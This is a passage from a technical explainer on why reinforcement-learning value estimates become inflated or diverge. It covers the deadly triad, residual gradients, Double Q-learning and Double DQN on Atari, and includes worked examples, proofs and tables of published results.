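The values grow only when bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning are present together, a combination the field now calls the deadly triad. Learning here is off-policy, even though the environment offers no choices, because the algorithm trains on states in different proportions than an agent moving through the environment would visit them.

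Removing any one ingredient stops the growth in the two-state example. The runs in the table start from $w = 1$, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a step size of 0.1.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| First state only, all three ingredients present | Both values grow by 8% per update |
| No bootstrapping: the target is the observed return, 0 | Both values shrink by 10% per update |
| No function approximation: each state has its own table entry | The first value rises from 1 to 1.8 and stops; the second stays at 2 |
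| Closer to on-policy: three updates of the second state for each one of the first | Both values shrink by about 4% per round of four updates |

The table-entry case still ends with unsupported value, because the algorithm never trains the second state, which keeps its starting value of 2. But updating the first state no longer raises the second state's value, so the target stays at 1.8 and the unsupported value is bounded.

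Less bootstrapping can be enough to stop the weight from growing. If the algorithm observes $n$ rewards before it uses an estimate, the target for the first state is $\gamma^n \cdot 2w$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this target is below $w$ when $n$ is at least 7, so the weight shrinks.

A target network is an older copy of the approximator that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally and uses to compute the estimates in the targets. It is a common way to stabilise training, but it does not remove any of the three ingredients. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that in the two-state example it slows the divergence without preventing it. While the copy holds the weight $w$, the target for the first state stays at $1.8w$. If the algorithm trains only this state until the estimate reaches the target, the new weight is $1.8w$, and the next copy starts from there. Ten refreshes multiply the weight by about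 357.

A more flexible approximator can make the example converge. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable number $u$, so that the two values became $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$, and trained both states equally often. The values first seemed to diverge and then returned to zero. A larger $u$ brings the ratio of the two values closer to 1, so an update to the first state raises its target by less. At $\gamma = 0.9$ with small steps, $u$ rises towards 3, and $w$ begins to shrink once $u$ passes about 2.35. The same paper reports similar temporary surges in deep networks trained on Atari games.

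### Why the policy's own visits restore convergence

In the two-state example, training on the second state lowers $w$. The estimate there is $2w$ and the target is $2\gamma w$, so the update changes $w$ by $-4\alpha(1-\gamma)w$. If the algorithm trains the second state $n$ times for each update of the first, the total change for small steps is

$$\alpha\,[(2\gamma - 1) - 4(1-\gamma)n]\,w.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the weight shrinks if the second state is updated more than twice for each update of the first. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 25 updates of the second state to outweigh one update of the first. An agent that moves through this environment reaches the second state after one step and stays there forever, so it eventually updates that state enough for the weight to shrink at any discount factor below 1. A simulation that restarts in the first state every ten steps updates the second state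 only nine times per restart, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the weight would still grow.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general convergence result for linear approximators, in which each value is a weighted sum of fixed features. If the policy is fixed and the agent trains on states as it visits them in one endless run, temporal-difference learning converges with probability 1 under some technical conditions.

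With zero rewards, the central step of the argument takes only a few lines. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the list of weights. In a linear approximator, multiplying each weight by its feature and adding up gives the value $V(s)$. An update in state $s$ with next state $s'$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{w} = \alpha\,[\gamma V(s)V(s') - V(s)^2].$$

If this quantity is negative, a small step makes the list of weights shorter. The product $V(s)V(s')$ is never larger than the average of $V(s)^2$ and $V(s')^2$. In the long run, every state the agent enters is also the state it leaves next, so $s$ and $s'$ have the same distribution and their squared values have the same average. It follows that

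$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{w}] \le -\alpha(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s)^2].$$

The weights shrink on average until the value of every visited state is zero. This argument fails if only the first of the two states is trained, because the average of $V(s)^2$ is then $w^2$ and the average of $V(s')^2$ is $4w^2$. In the star problem, the targets also come from a state whose value is much higher than most of the values being trained.

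When there are rewards, the learned values may converge to inexact limits. For one-step learning, the theorem bounds the error in the limit by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error the approximator could achieve, with errors weighted by how often the agent visits each state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that factor is 100, though a footnote gives a tighter factor of about 7. With zero rewards, the smallest achievable error is zero, so the learned values converge to zero.

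Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a converse result that, for any fixed proportions in which an algorithm samples states, there is an environment with zero costs and an approximator with a single weight for which the estimates diverge. A sampling scheme that ignores the environment's transitions therefore cannot guarantee convergence in general.

The guarantee does not extend to every approximator. The same paper contains an example with three states, zero costs and on-policy training in which the values of a nonlinear, one-parameter approximator still diverge. As the parameter increases, the three values, plotted as a point in space, move outwards along a spiral around the origin, where all values are zero. The targets are the current point rotated and moved closer to the origin. But at the new angle, the nearest point on the spiral is further out than the starting point. Fitting the approximator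 to its targets thus increases the values, even though the targets are smaller. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy acknowledged that the construction is contrived and left open whether neural networks could behave this way. Research from 2023 onwards found related feedback in such networks.

### When the policy changes with the estimates

The convergence theorem assumes a fixed policy, but a greedy agent changes its policy whenever its estimates change enough. Fairbank and Alonso (2011), in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, constructed a problem in which this causes instability. An agent starts at position 0 on a line and makes two moves of any length. It receives a penalty for each move, equal to a constant times the squared length, and a final penalty equal to the square of its position. Staying at 0 is optimal and gives a return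 of 0. The agent estimates values with quadratic functions of position and picks the moves that look best under those estimates.

Fairbank and Alonso proved that the weights diverge for some methods that learn the slope of the value function. For temporal-difference learning and Sarsa, a related method that learns action values, the evidence comes from simulations with a small amount of random exploration. In the one-step versions, the weights ended in a repeating cycle after billions of iterations, so they neither settled nor grew without limit.

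TD(1)'s weights grew under the greedy policy, which is more surprising because TD(1) does not bootstrap. Its target is the full observed return, so with a fixed policy it performs ordinary gradient descent on the prediction error. Removing bootstrapping is therefore enough for stability when the policy is fixed, but may not be when each update also changes which returns the agent observes.

Some rewards in this problem are nonzero, and Fairbank and Alonso tracked the size of the weights, not whether the estimates exceeded the best possible return, so it is not a clear example of unsupported value. It does show that learning can become unstable for another reason. Without the exploration noise, the temporal-difference methods settled, but on a worse policy than staying at 0.

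### Following the gradient through the target

Baird's remedy starts from a peculiarity of the ordinary update. Temporal-difference learning treats the target as a constant, although the target depends on the same weights as the estimate. Baird proposed to reduce the squared difference between target and estimate by gradient descent, taking both into account. His residual gradient update is

$$\Delta\mathbf{w} = \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]\,[\,\nabla V(s) - \gamma\nabla V(s')\,],$$

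where $\nabla V(s)$ lists how much $V(s)$ changes with each weight. The ordinary update lacks the term $\gamma\nabla V(s')$.

For the first of the two states, the second bracket is $1 - 2\gamma$, and the update becomes $\Delta w = -\alpha(2\gamma-1)^2 w$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the weight by 0.936, whereas the ordinary update multiplied it by 1.08. The estimate falls even though its target is higher, but the target falls 1.8 times as fast, so the difference between them shrinks.

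The method can be very slow, because when all values are inflated equally, the gap between each value and its target is small. In the single-state loop with no reward, each residual gradient update multiplies the value by $1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step size of 0.1, shrinking an inflated value to 1% of its starting size takes about 460,000 updates, a hundred times as many as with the ordinary update.

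Random environments add another difficulty because an agent observes only one random next state at a time. The goal is to minimise the square of the average difference between target and estimate, but gradient descent on single samples minimises the average of the squared differences, which is larger by the variance of the target. Gradient descent therefore also reduces this variance, by making the values of possible next states more alike than they should be.

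Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability. B gives a reward of 1, C gives 0, and the episode ends. With no discounting, the true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. Minimising the sampled squared differences instead gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, even in a table with a separate entry for each state. The method was meant to prevent divergence, but it gives C a positive value that no reward supports.

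The correction requires two independent samples of the next state, one for each bracket in the update, although one sample is enough in a deterministic environment. A simulator can return to A and draw again, but an agent in the physical world usually can't, unless it comes back to the same state by chance.

To recover some speed, Baird introduced a wider class of residual algorithms that multiply the term $\gamma\nabla V(s')$ by a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the update is ordinary temporal-difference learning, and at 1 it is the residual gradient. In the two-state example at $\gamma = 0.9$, any number above 0.56 makes the weight shrink.

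Gradient-based temporal-difference methods, introduced from 2008 onwards, avoid the need for two samples by learning a second set of weights that estimates the average error. They prevent divergence in Baird's problem, but they learn slowly. In *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, Yao (2023) tested one of these methods, TDC, on a seven-state version with $\gamma = 0.9$. With the best step sizes tested, the value error was still above 2 after 10,000 steps. The second set of weights quickly learned to predict the errors, after which TDC made nearly the same updates as Baird's residual gradient. In the central state, each update removed only 0.025% of the remaining value. A newer method, Impression GTD, brought the error close to zero much faster by training on batches of stored experience.

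Few deep reinforcement learning systems use such methods. Van Hasselt and colleagues observed in 2018 that researchers had mostly not extended them to nonlinear approximators and that few practitioners had adopted them.

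## 2010: Double Q-learning and separating choice from evaluation

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed that random rewards alone can badly inflate values, even in a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Such a table has neither the approximation errors that Thrun and Schwartz blamed for inflated values nor the shared parameters that the examples from 1995 to 1997 depended on. As a remedy, the paper proposed choosing the action that looks best in one set of estimates and taking its value from another set.

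### Every bet worth more than $20

The first experiment was a game of roulette. The player can bet $1 in any of 170 ways or walk away. Every bet loses about 5 cents on average, except the one on the five numbers 00, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which loses about 8 cents. After a bet, the player faces the same 171 choices again and never runs out of money. Walking away ends the episode with a reward of 0, and no policy does better than that on average, so any positive estimate for a bet is unsupported.

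All estimates started at 0, and in each trial the algorithm updated all 171 actions once, with a discount factor of 0.95. After 100,000 trials, Q-learning still assigned these values to the bets:

| Step size at update $n$ | Estimated value of each bet |
|---|---|
| $1/n$ | $22.63 to $22.67 |
| $1/n^{0.8}$ | $9.58 to $9.64 |

The estimates in each row are nearly identical, so a few lucky bets can't account for the inflation. In the first two trials, one bet's luck spreads to the rest. With a step size of $1/n$, the first update replaces each estimate with its target. A winning bet on a single number earns $35, so its estimate becomes 35, while the estimate for a losing bet becomes −1. In the second trial, every bet's target includes the largest estimate, so a bet that loses again has the target $-1 + 0.95 \cdot 35 = 32.25$. The step size is now 1/2, so after two losses the bet's estimate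 is halfway between −1 and 32.25, or about 15.6.

### Why the inflation lasts

Q-learning provably converges when its values are stored in a table, so the estimates would eventually fall to their true values. By the end of the roulette experiment, most of the noise had already averaged out. The result of a single-number bet has a standard deviation of about $5.76, so an average over 100,000 trials is typically off by only 2 cents. Most of the $22 is left over from the early trials, and discounting removes it very slowly.

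In the single-state loop with no reward, step sizes of $1/n$ made an inflated value shrink roughly like $n^{-(1-\gamma)}$, which is $n^{-0.05}$ at this discount factor. If all noise had stopped after 100,000 trials and every bet had lost exactly its average of 5 cents from then on, the estimates would have needed more than 40 billion trials to fall by half. With step sizes of $1/n^{0.8}$, they would have halved by about trial 290,000. Even-Dar and Mansour had proved in general that learning time is exponential with the first kind of step size and polynomial with the second.

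Better step sizes reduce the harm from overestimation but don't eliminate it. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) calculated how many samples Q-learning needs to bring every estimate close to $Q^*$ when the step sizes are well chosen. If each state has only one action, the target has no alternatives to maximize over, and the number of samples grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. With two or more actions, the number for Q-learning grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$. Li and colleagues constructed an environment with four states and two actions in which Q-learning needs that many samples, which shows that the bound is not loose.

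The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to overestimation in plain Q-learning. A variant of Q-learning that reduces the noise in its targets achieves the best possible rate. In 2021, Li and colleagues considered it unclear whether Double Q-learning provably needs fewer samples than Q-learning.

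### Two sets of estimates

When a lucky error gives an action the highest estimate, taking the maximum also includes that error in the action's value. The double estimator avoids this by randomly splitting the samples into two halves and computing one set of estimates, A, from the first half and another, B, from the second. It finds the action with the highest estimate in A, then uses that action's estimate in B as its value.

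This value can't be too high on average if B is independent of A and each estimate in B is right on average. Whichever action A picks, the errors in B didn't influence the choice, so B's estimate for that action still averages its true value. Averaging over A's possible choices therefore gives a weighted average of true values, which can't exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest if A always picks one of the best actions, and it is lower if A sometimes picks a worse one.

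The double estimator has no bias in the zero-reward environment with five equally good actions, where taking the maximum kept the value at 66 without any reward to support it. Whichever action A picks, B's estimate for it is right on average, and discounting brings the value back to 0.

When the actions' true values differ, the double estimator is too low. For example, two actions might have true values that differ by $d$, where $d$ is between 0 and 2, and estimates that are each too high or too low by 1 with equal chance. A then picks the worse action only when its estimate is too high and the better action's estimate is too low, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, the double estimator is therefore too low by $d/4$, while the ordinary maximum is too high by $(2-d)/4$.

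| Difference in true value | Bias of the maximum | Bias of the double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The double estimator has the larger error in the third row. The comparison also favors the double estimator, because it assumes that both methods have equally noisy estimates, whereas splitting a fixed amount of data in half makes the estimates from each half noisier.

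In the 2013 paper on estimating a maximum, van Hasselt treated the double estimator as a form of cross-validation, which fits a model to one part of the data and tests it on another. He showed that the negative bias can exceed the positive one for every version of cross-validation. He also explained why no estimator is right on average for all possible sets of true values, at least for normally distributed errors and several other common types. As the true values shift, the average of any reasonable estimator changes smoothly, but the largest true value bends sharply at the point where one action overtakes another. So a designer who doesn't know the true values in advance can choose the direction of an algorithm's bias but can't guarantee that it has none.

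### The algorithm

Double Q-learning applies the double estimator to the value of the next state. It keeps two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, and repeats the following steps:

1. In state $s$, choose an action $a$ using both tables, for example by taking the action with the highest average estimate most of the time and a random action otherwise.
2. Observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. Pick one of the two tables at random to update.
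4. If it is $Q^A$, find the action $a^*$ with the highest estimate $Q^A(s',a^*)$, and move $Q^A(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q^B(s',a^*)$.
5. If it is $Q^B$, find the action $b^*$ with the highest estimate $Q^B(s',b^*)$, and move $Q^B(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q^A(s',b^*)$.
6. Continue from $s'$.

Suppose the next state has two actions, with estimates of 3 and 1 in $Q^A$ and 0.5 and 2 in $Q^B$. The reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and the algorithm is updating $Q^A$. The first action has the higher estimate in $Q^A$, so the target uses that action's estimate in $Q^B$, which gives $0.95 \cdot 0.5 = 0.475$. Q-learning with $Q^A$ alone would have used $0.95 \cdot 3 = 2.85$.

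Each experience updates only one table, which keeps the two tables' errors mostly separate. They aren't fully independent, because each table takes its targets from the other. Using two tables also doesn't remove an error that both share. If every entry in both tables starts at 10 and the true values are lower, the first targets are inflated whichever table evaluates the action. The proof for the double estimator therefore shows that the choice of action adds no upward bias to a target, but the target can still be too high for other reasons.

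Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under nearly the same conditions as Q-learning. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, $\gamma$ must be below 1, and the rewards must have finite variance. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and both tables must receive infinitely many updates. The step sizes must sum to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum.

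The proof compares each update of $Q^A$ with an ordinary Q-learning update. The two differ only by $\gamma\,[Q^B(s',a^*) - Q^A(s',a^*)]$, so it is enough to show that the tables converge to each other. Because the algorithm picks which table to update at random, the expected change in their difference depends on $\gamma\,[Q^A(s',b^*) - Q^B(s',a^*)]$. If this is positive, it is at most $\gamma$ times the largest current difference between the tables, because $a^*$ has the highest estimate in $Q^A$ at $s'$ and so $Q^A(s',b^*)$ can't exceed $Q^A(s',a^*)$. The same argument with the tables exchanged covers the negative case. On average, each update therefore moves the difference towards a value smaller than the largest current difference, and the difference shrinks to zero.

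The theorem gives no reason to prefer Double Q-learning, because both algorithms converge to the same values, so its advantage has to come from its estimates before convergence. In roulette, those estimates approached the true values much faster than Q-learning's and showed no significant underestimation. The double estimator can underestimate only slightly in that game, because placing a bet instead of walking away loses only about 5 cents on average.

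### Better policies with equally wrong values

The second experiment used a 3×3 grid. The agent starts in one corner and must reach the opposite corner. Each step before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, an average of −1. Any action in the goal square gives +5 and ends the episode. The best policy takes five actions and earns an average of 0.2 per step. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the best action in the starting square is worth about 0.36.

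Double Q-learning earned much more reward per step than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting square was hardly closer to 0.36 than Q-learning's. Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, reran the experiment with rewards drawn uniformly from a range and found that Q-learning's estimate was too high and Double Q-learning's was too low.

Double Q-learning probably learns the better policy because the agent's choices depend only on how the actions rank. A few lucky rewards of +10 raise Q-learning's estimates for wandering around the grid, so the agent delays going to the goal. Estimates that are too low for further steps make the goal relatively attractive. In preliminary tests, van Hasselt found that a higher discount factor made Q-learning do worse in the grid but hardly affected Double Q-learning.

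A simpler example, from Sutton and Barto's textbook, shows the effect on a single decision. In state A, the agent can go right, which ends the episode, or left, which leads to state B. Both moves give a reward of 0. B has many actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward that has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left is therefore always a mistake. An agent that chooses at random 10% of the time would ideally go left in 5% of episodes.

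With a constant step size of 0.1, Q-learning at first goes left far more often than right. The rewards sampled from most of B's actions have been more than 0.1 above or below their true mean, and the largest estimate makes B look valuable. After several hundred episodes in Zhu and Rigotti's runs, Q-learning still went left about 5% more often than it should, compared with about 1% for Double Q-learning. The noise never averages out because a constant step size gives recent rewards a fixed weight. In the long run, each estimate in B still has a standard deviation of about 0.23, more than twice the true disadvantage of going left.

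Without noise in the rewards, there is little bias to remove, and a second table may only slow learning down. In the nine-square grid, the methods differed little once Zhu and Rigotti narrowed the rewards to between −2 and 0. They also tested a walk along a cliff, where the reward is always −1 for each step and −100 for falling off. Double Q-learning had no advantage there, and it did much worse than Q-learning when exploration decreased over time. They suspect that the alternating updates are responsible, since each table learns from only some of the experience. This qualifies van Hasselt's argument that the method loses no data efficiency because the agent can use both tables to choose its actions.

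Their own method, Self-correcting Q-learning, keeps a single table. It chooses the next action by extrapolating from the last two versions of the estimates, and a parameter sets how far to extrapolate. In the grid, a setting of 2 brought the starting value very close to 0.36, while 1 left it too high and 4 made it slightly too low. The ideal setting depends on the noise, which is usually unknown.

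### When underestimates sustain themselves

The double estimator's negative bias also feeds into later targets. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, studied where the values end up when the noise never fades. In each round of their model, every action in a state has an exact target, computed from the current state values. The model then adds random errors to the targets twice, independently, to produce two sets of estimates. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimate in the first set, and that action's estimate in the second set becomes the new value of the state.

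A fixed point of this process is a set of state values that stays the same on average from one round to the next. Ren and colleagues proved that every fixed point equals the true value of an actual policy, though possibly a random one. Let $\tilde\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that action $a$ comes out on top in the first set. The errors in the second set are independent of this choice and average zero, so they drop out, and a fixed point must satisfy

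$$V(s) = \sum_a \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\,\big(R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward. This is the Bellman equation for the policy $\tilde\pi$. An agent that acted this way would collect the predicted return, so reward backs all of the value and none of it is unsupported.

Ren and colleagues also describe the bias as an "imaginary reward". Any fixed point of a noisy method is the best possible value in a modified environment, where each state gives its usual reward plus the average bias of the update. In the zero-reward environment with five actions, the maximum adds an imaginary reward of 2/3 per step. With the double estimator, the imaginary reward is never positive, so it can lower values but not raise them.

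But the double estimator can have more than one fixed point. In Ren and colleagues' example, the agent starts in a state where it can stay for a reward of 1.1 or leave for a reward of 1. Leaving takes it to a second state, where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying forever is worth 110 and the second state is worth 100. The errors are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

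Leaving has a target of $1 + 0.99 \cdot 100 = 100$. Let $D$ be the amount by which the target for staying exceeds this:

$$D = 1.1 + 0.99\,V - 100,$$

where $V$ is the current value of the first state. For $D$ between 0 and 2, staying comes out on top with probability $p = 1 - (2-D)^2/8$, and above 2 it always does. The new value averages $100 + pD$, so a fixed point must satisfy $V = 100 + pD$. The equation has three solutions.

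| Value of the first state | Probability of staying | A nearby value tends to move |
|---|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% | towards it |
| 101.159 | 92.9% | away from it |
| 110 | 100% | towards it |

At the lowest solution, the targets differ by only 0.26, so errors of up to 1 often reverse their order. The agent leaves in 38% of rounds, which holds down the value of staying, and that low value keeps the targets close together. The average update moves the value toward 100.162 if it starts below 101.159 and toward 110 if it starts above. Without the errors, even an agent at 100.162 would choose to stay and earn the full 110.

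Several fixed points are possible because an increase in one target can produce a larger increase in the average result. When staying becomes more valuable, the agent gets more for staying and also stays more often. At $D = 1$, raising the target for staying by 0.01 raises the average new value by about 0.011. Ren and colleagues proved that whenever an algorithm's average result can respond this strongly to one target, the algorithm has several fixed points in some environment. Clipped targets, a later variant of the double estimator, can also lead to several fixed points.

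An ordinary maximum can't respond this strongly, because it never rises by more than the largest increase in its inputs. Ren and colleagues left open whether Q-learning could have several fixed points for some other reason, but in their model it can't. With $\gamma$ below 1, each round brings any two sets of values closer together, so only one can stay unchanged. But in the two-state example, Q-learning's only fixed point gives the first state a value of about 133.5, of which 23.5 is unsupported. Double Q-learning adds no unsupported value but may settle almost 10 too low.

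### How long the agent stays stuck

The values in Ren and colleagues' model keep fluctuating, so a series of lucky errors can carry the agent past 101.159. The researchers simulated a thousand runs with normally distributed errors and small steps, starting from estimates of 100. After 200,000 rounds, nearly a third of the runs had still not found the best solution. They cite the Atari game Zaxxon as a possible practical case. An agent using Double DQN, the deep-network version of the method, went a long time there without learning to fly through a gate in a wall.

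Their remedy, doubly bounded Q-learning, adds a lower limit to the target. A second estimator builds a simple table from the recorded transitions and computes the best return achievable with only the recorded actions. The method then uses the higher of this value and the usual target. In the two-state example, a lower limit of 100.5 was enough to get the agent out of the poor solution, although the true value is 110.

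Ren and colleagues also tested the methods on a thousand randomly generated environments with ten states and five actions each, at $\gamma = 0.99$. For the doubly bounded method, they estimated the transitions from ten samples for each state-action pair.

| Method | Average error of the values | Return of the learned policy, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | +33.15 | −0.73 |
| Double Q-learning | −16.36 | −0.68 |
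| Doubly bounded | +0.53 | −0.62 |

The value errors differ greatly, but the policies are almost equally good. Ren and colleagues explain that random environments are so densely connected that many policies perform almost as well as the best one. They expect value errors to matter more in tasks where an early choice rules out later options.

The lower limit is safe only if the second estimator isn't too high itself. Otherwise, the method passes the excess on to every earlier state, so those states again have value that no reward supports. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by ignoring actions that the agent has never tried, but merging similar states into one table entry can still introduce errors.

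The guarantee that reward supports every fixed point also depends on the model's assumptions. Ren and colleagues give both sets of estimates the same targets, whereas each table in van Hasselt's algorithm has its own. More importantly, the proof requires the errors in the two sets to be independent. If an error that raises an action's estimate in the first set tends to raise it in the second as well, the chosen action's value is again too high on average. Two tables that learn from separate experiences have nearly independent errors, but two neural networks trained on the same data may share many of theirs.

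## From 2015: Measuring inflated values in deep networks

Researchers can compute the true values in a roulette game or a nine-square grid and measure the error in the estimates. They cannot do this for most video games, and until 2015 it was unclear whether the neural networks that had begun to play these games overestimated much, or whether doing so made them play worse. Van Hasselt and colleagues investigated both questions by comparing a network's predictions with the returns the agent actually obtained.

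### The deep Q-network

They tested the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). DQN plays games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. It takes the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs a value estimate for each available action. It learns with the usual Q-learning target. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that the same settings would work in games with very different scores.

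Training a neural network on each step as it happens is risky because successive screens are nearly identical and the data depend on the current policy. An agent that prefers to move left collects most of its data on the left, and if it starts to prefer moving right, its data shift to the right. Mnih and colleagues warned that this feedback could leave the network stuck in a bad solution or make its parameters diverge.

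DQN's remedy was experience replay, a technique from the early 1990s. The agent stores its most recent million steps and trains on random batches of 32. Each batch mixes situations from many past policies, and the agent can reuse each step in several updates. But most of the data come from older policies, so the learning is off-policy. DQN therefore has all three ingredients of the deadly triad, plus a maximum in the target.

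The 2015 version of DQN also uses a target network, the occasionally refreshed copy described earlier. If $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta^-$ for the copied ones, the target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-).$$

The algorithm refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps. Between refreshes, an update can't raise its own target, but in the two-state example this only slowed the growth.

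Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in the seven games they tried. To follow the agent's progress, they collected a fixed set of states before training and tracked the average of the highest value estimate in each. This average rose smoothly while the game scores fluctuated, so it seemed to be the better measure. But overestimation would also raise it, and they did not compare the estimates with the returns the agent obtained.

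### A lower bound for any kind of error

Van Hasselt and colleagues argued that Q-learning should overestimate values even in Atari games, because estimates are always inaccurate during learning and taking the maximum favours errors on the high side, whatever caused them. Atari had seemed a favourable case for Q-learning. The versions in these experiments were deterministic, so they had no random rewards like those that misled Q-learning in roulette, and a deep network is flexible enough to represent complicated values.

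Their theorem concerns a state in which all $m$ actions have the same true value $V^*$. The estimates are right on average across the actions, so the errors $\epsilon_a$ sum to zero, but their mean squared error is $C > 0$. Then

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\ge\; V^* + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

A short proof starts from the largest error, $M$. The differences $M - \epsilon_a$ are never negative, and they add up to $mM$ because the errors sum to zero. The squares of non-negative numbers can't add up to more than the square of their sum, so

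$$\sum_a (M-\epsilon_a)^2 \le m^2M^2.$$

Expanding the left side gives $mM^2 + mC$. It follows that $C \le (m-1)M^2$, which is the theorem.

With five actions and a mean squared error of 1, the largest estimate is at least 0.5 too high. This minimum occurs when four estimates are 0.5 too high and the fifth is 2 too low. The minimum shrinks as the number of actions grows, but only because it describes this unusual arrangement of errors. In Thrun and Schwartz's formula for independent errors, the average overestimate grows with the number of actions.

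The theorem applies to every set of errors that meets its conditions, even if the errors aren't independent or random, whereas the 1993 formula gives an average. The errors must sum to zero, which excludes an error shared by all the actions. If a network's estimates in some state were all 3 too low, the maximum would be too low as well. Under the same conditions, the theorem shows that Double Q-learning's error can be zero, but doesn't guarantee it.

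Van Hasselt and colleagues used a small example to show that overestimation can arise without any noise. They took a line of states with ten equally good actions in each. For every action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at sampled states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring points each time. The ten curves differed where samples were missing, and the highest curve was above the true value almost everywhere. Raising the degree of the polynomials from 6 to 9 let them fit the samples, but increased the errors between samples and so made the overestimation worse. A more flexible approximator therefore does not reliably reduce overestimation when the data have gaps.

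### Predicted and obtained returns

To measure overestimation in DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues trained it for 50 million steps per game with $\gamma = 0.99$. At regular intervals they let the agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged its highest value estimate in each state it visited. After training, they ran the agent's best policy and averaged the discounted returns from each visited state. If the estimates were accurate, the two averages would agree at the end of training.

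DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, though by very different amounts. In Pong the overestimation was slight, and the agent still played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates rose so far that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. In both games, the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

The comparison probably understates the overestimation in those two games, because it uses the returns of the best policy found during training. By the end of training the agent was playing worse, so its returns would have been lower.

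Falling scores don't prove that the maximum was responsible, because feedback through shared parameters could also produce high values and poor play. Thrun and Schwartz's robot experiment hadn't settled which was the cause, but van Hasselt and colleagues could test this more directly by changing only the target.

### Double DQN

DQN already stores two sets of weights, the current ones and the copy. Double DQN uses the current network to choose the next action and the copy to evaluate it:

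$$r + \gamma\,Q\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\;\theta^-\big).$$

$\arg\max$ means the action with the highest estimate. Nothing else in DQN changed, including settings that Mnih and colleagues had tuned for it. The estimates came much closer to the obtained returns, and training in Asterix and Wizard of Wor became much more stable. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation had caused the instability in these games.

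Scores are on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the level of a human tester. In one test, the agent started each game in the usual way and played for up to five minutes. In the other, it started from positions a human expert had reached and played for up to 30 minutes.

| Test | Summary over 49 games | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start | Median | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Usual start | Mean | 241.1% | 330.3% |
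| Human positions | Median | 47.5% | 88.4% |
| Human positions | Mean | 122.0% | 273.1% |

Reducing overestimation helped overall, but not in every game. From the usual start, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18. Scores rose from 233% to 617% in Road Runner and from 70% to 180% in Asterix, but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede.

Double DQN is also only a partial double estimator. Immediately after each refresh, the copy is identical to the current network, so the target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning. In a tuned version, van Hasselt and colleagues tripled the time between refreshes, reduced random exploration and changed the output layer, and the median score from human positions rose to 116.7%. Each change improved performance, so the longer interval explains only part of the gain.

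Limiting the range of values an agent can represent can make Double Q-learning less important. *Rainbow* (2017) describes an agent that combines Double Q-learning with several other improvements to DQN and can only represent values between −10 and 10. Removing Double Q-learning changed the median score little. Actual returns were often above 10, so the agent underestimated them. The researchers suspected that the limit was counteracting the maximization bias, and expected Double Q-learning to matter more with a wider range.

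### Why uneven inflation changes the policy

Inflating all values by the same amount does not change the greedy policy, but the maximization bias usually varies between states, depending on the size of the errors and the number of nearly tied actions.

Suppose the agent can move to state X or state Y, with no reward for either move. X is worth 5 and has one action far better than the others. Y is worth 4.5 and has five equally good actions. If the errors in the value estimates are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the highest estimate in X is correct on average, because no error can lift a bad action above the good one. The highest estimate in Y averages $4.5 + 0.67 = 5.17$. A target built from these maxima makes moving to Y look better on average, and the agent loses 0.5 before discounting if it goes there. If the highest estimate in X had also been 0.67 too high, the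 agent would have preferred X.

Bootstrapping then inflates the targets for states that lead to Y as well, so the agent may learn to prefer whole routes that end there. Van Hasselt and colleagues thought that this wrong information about which states are better did more harm than the overestimation itself. Pong fits this explanation, because DQN played it optimally despite slightly overestimating values.

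### Soft divergence

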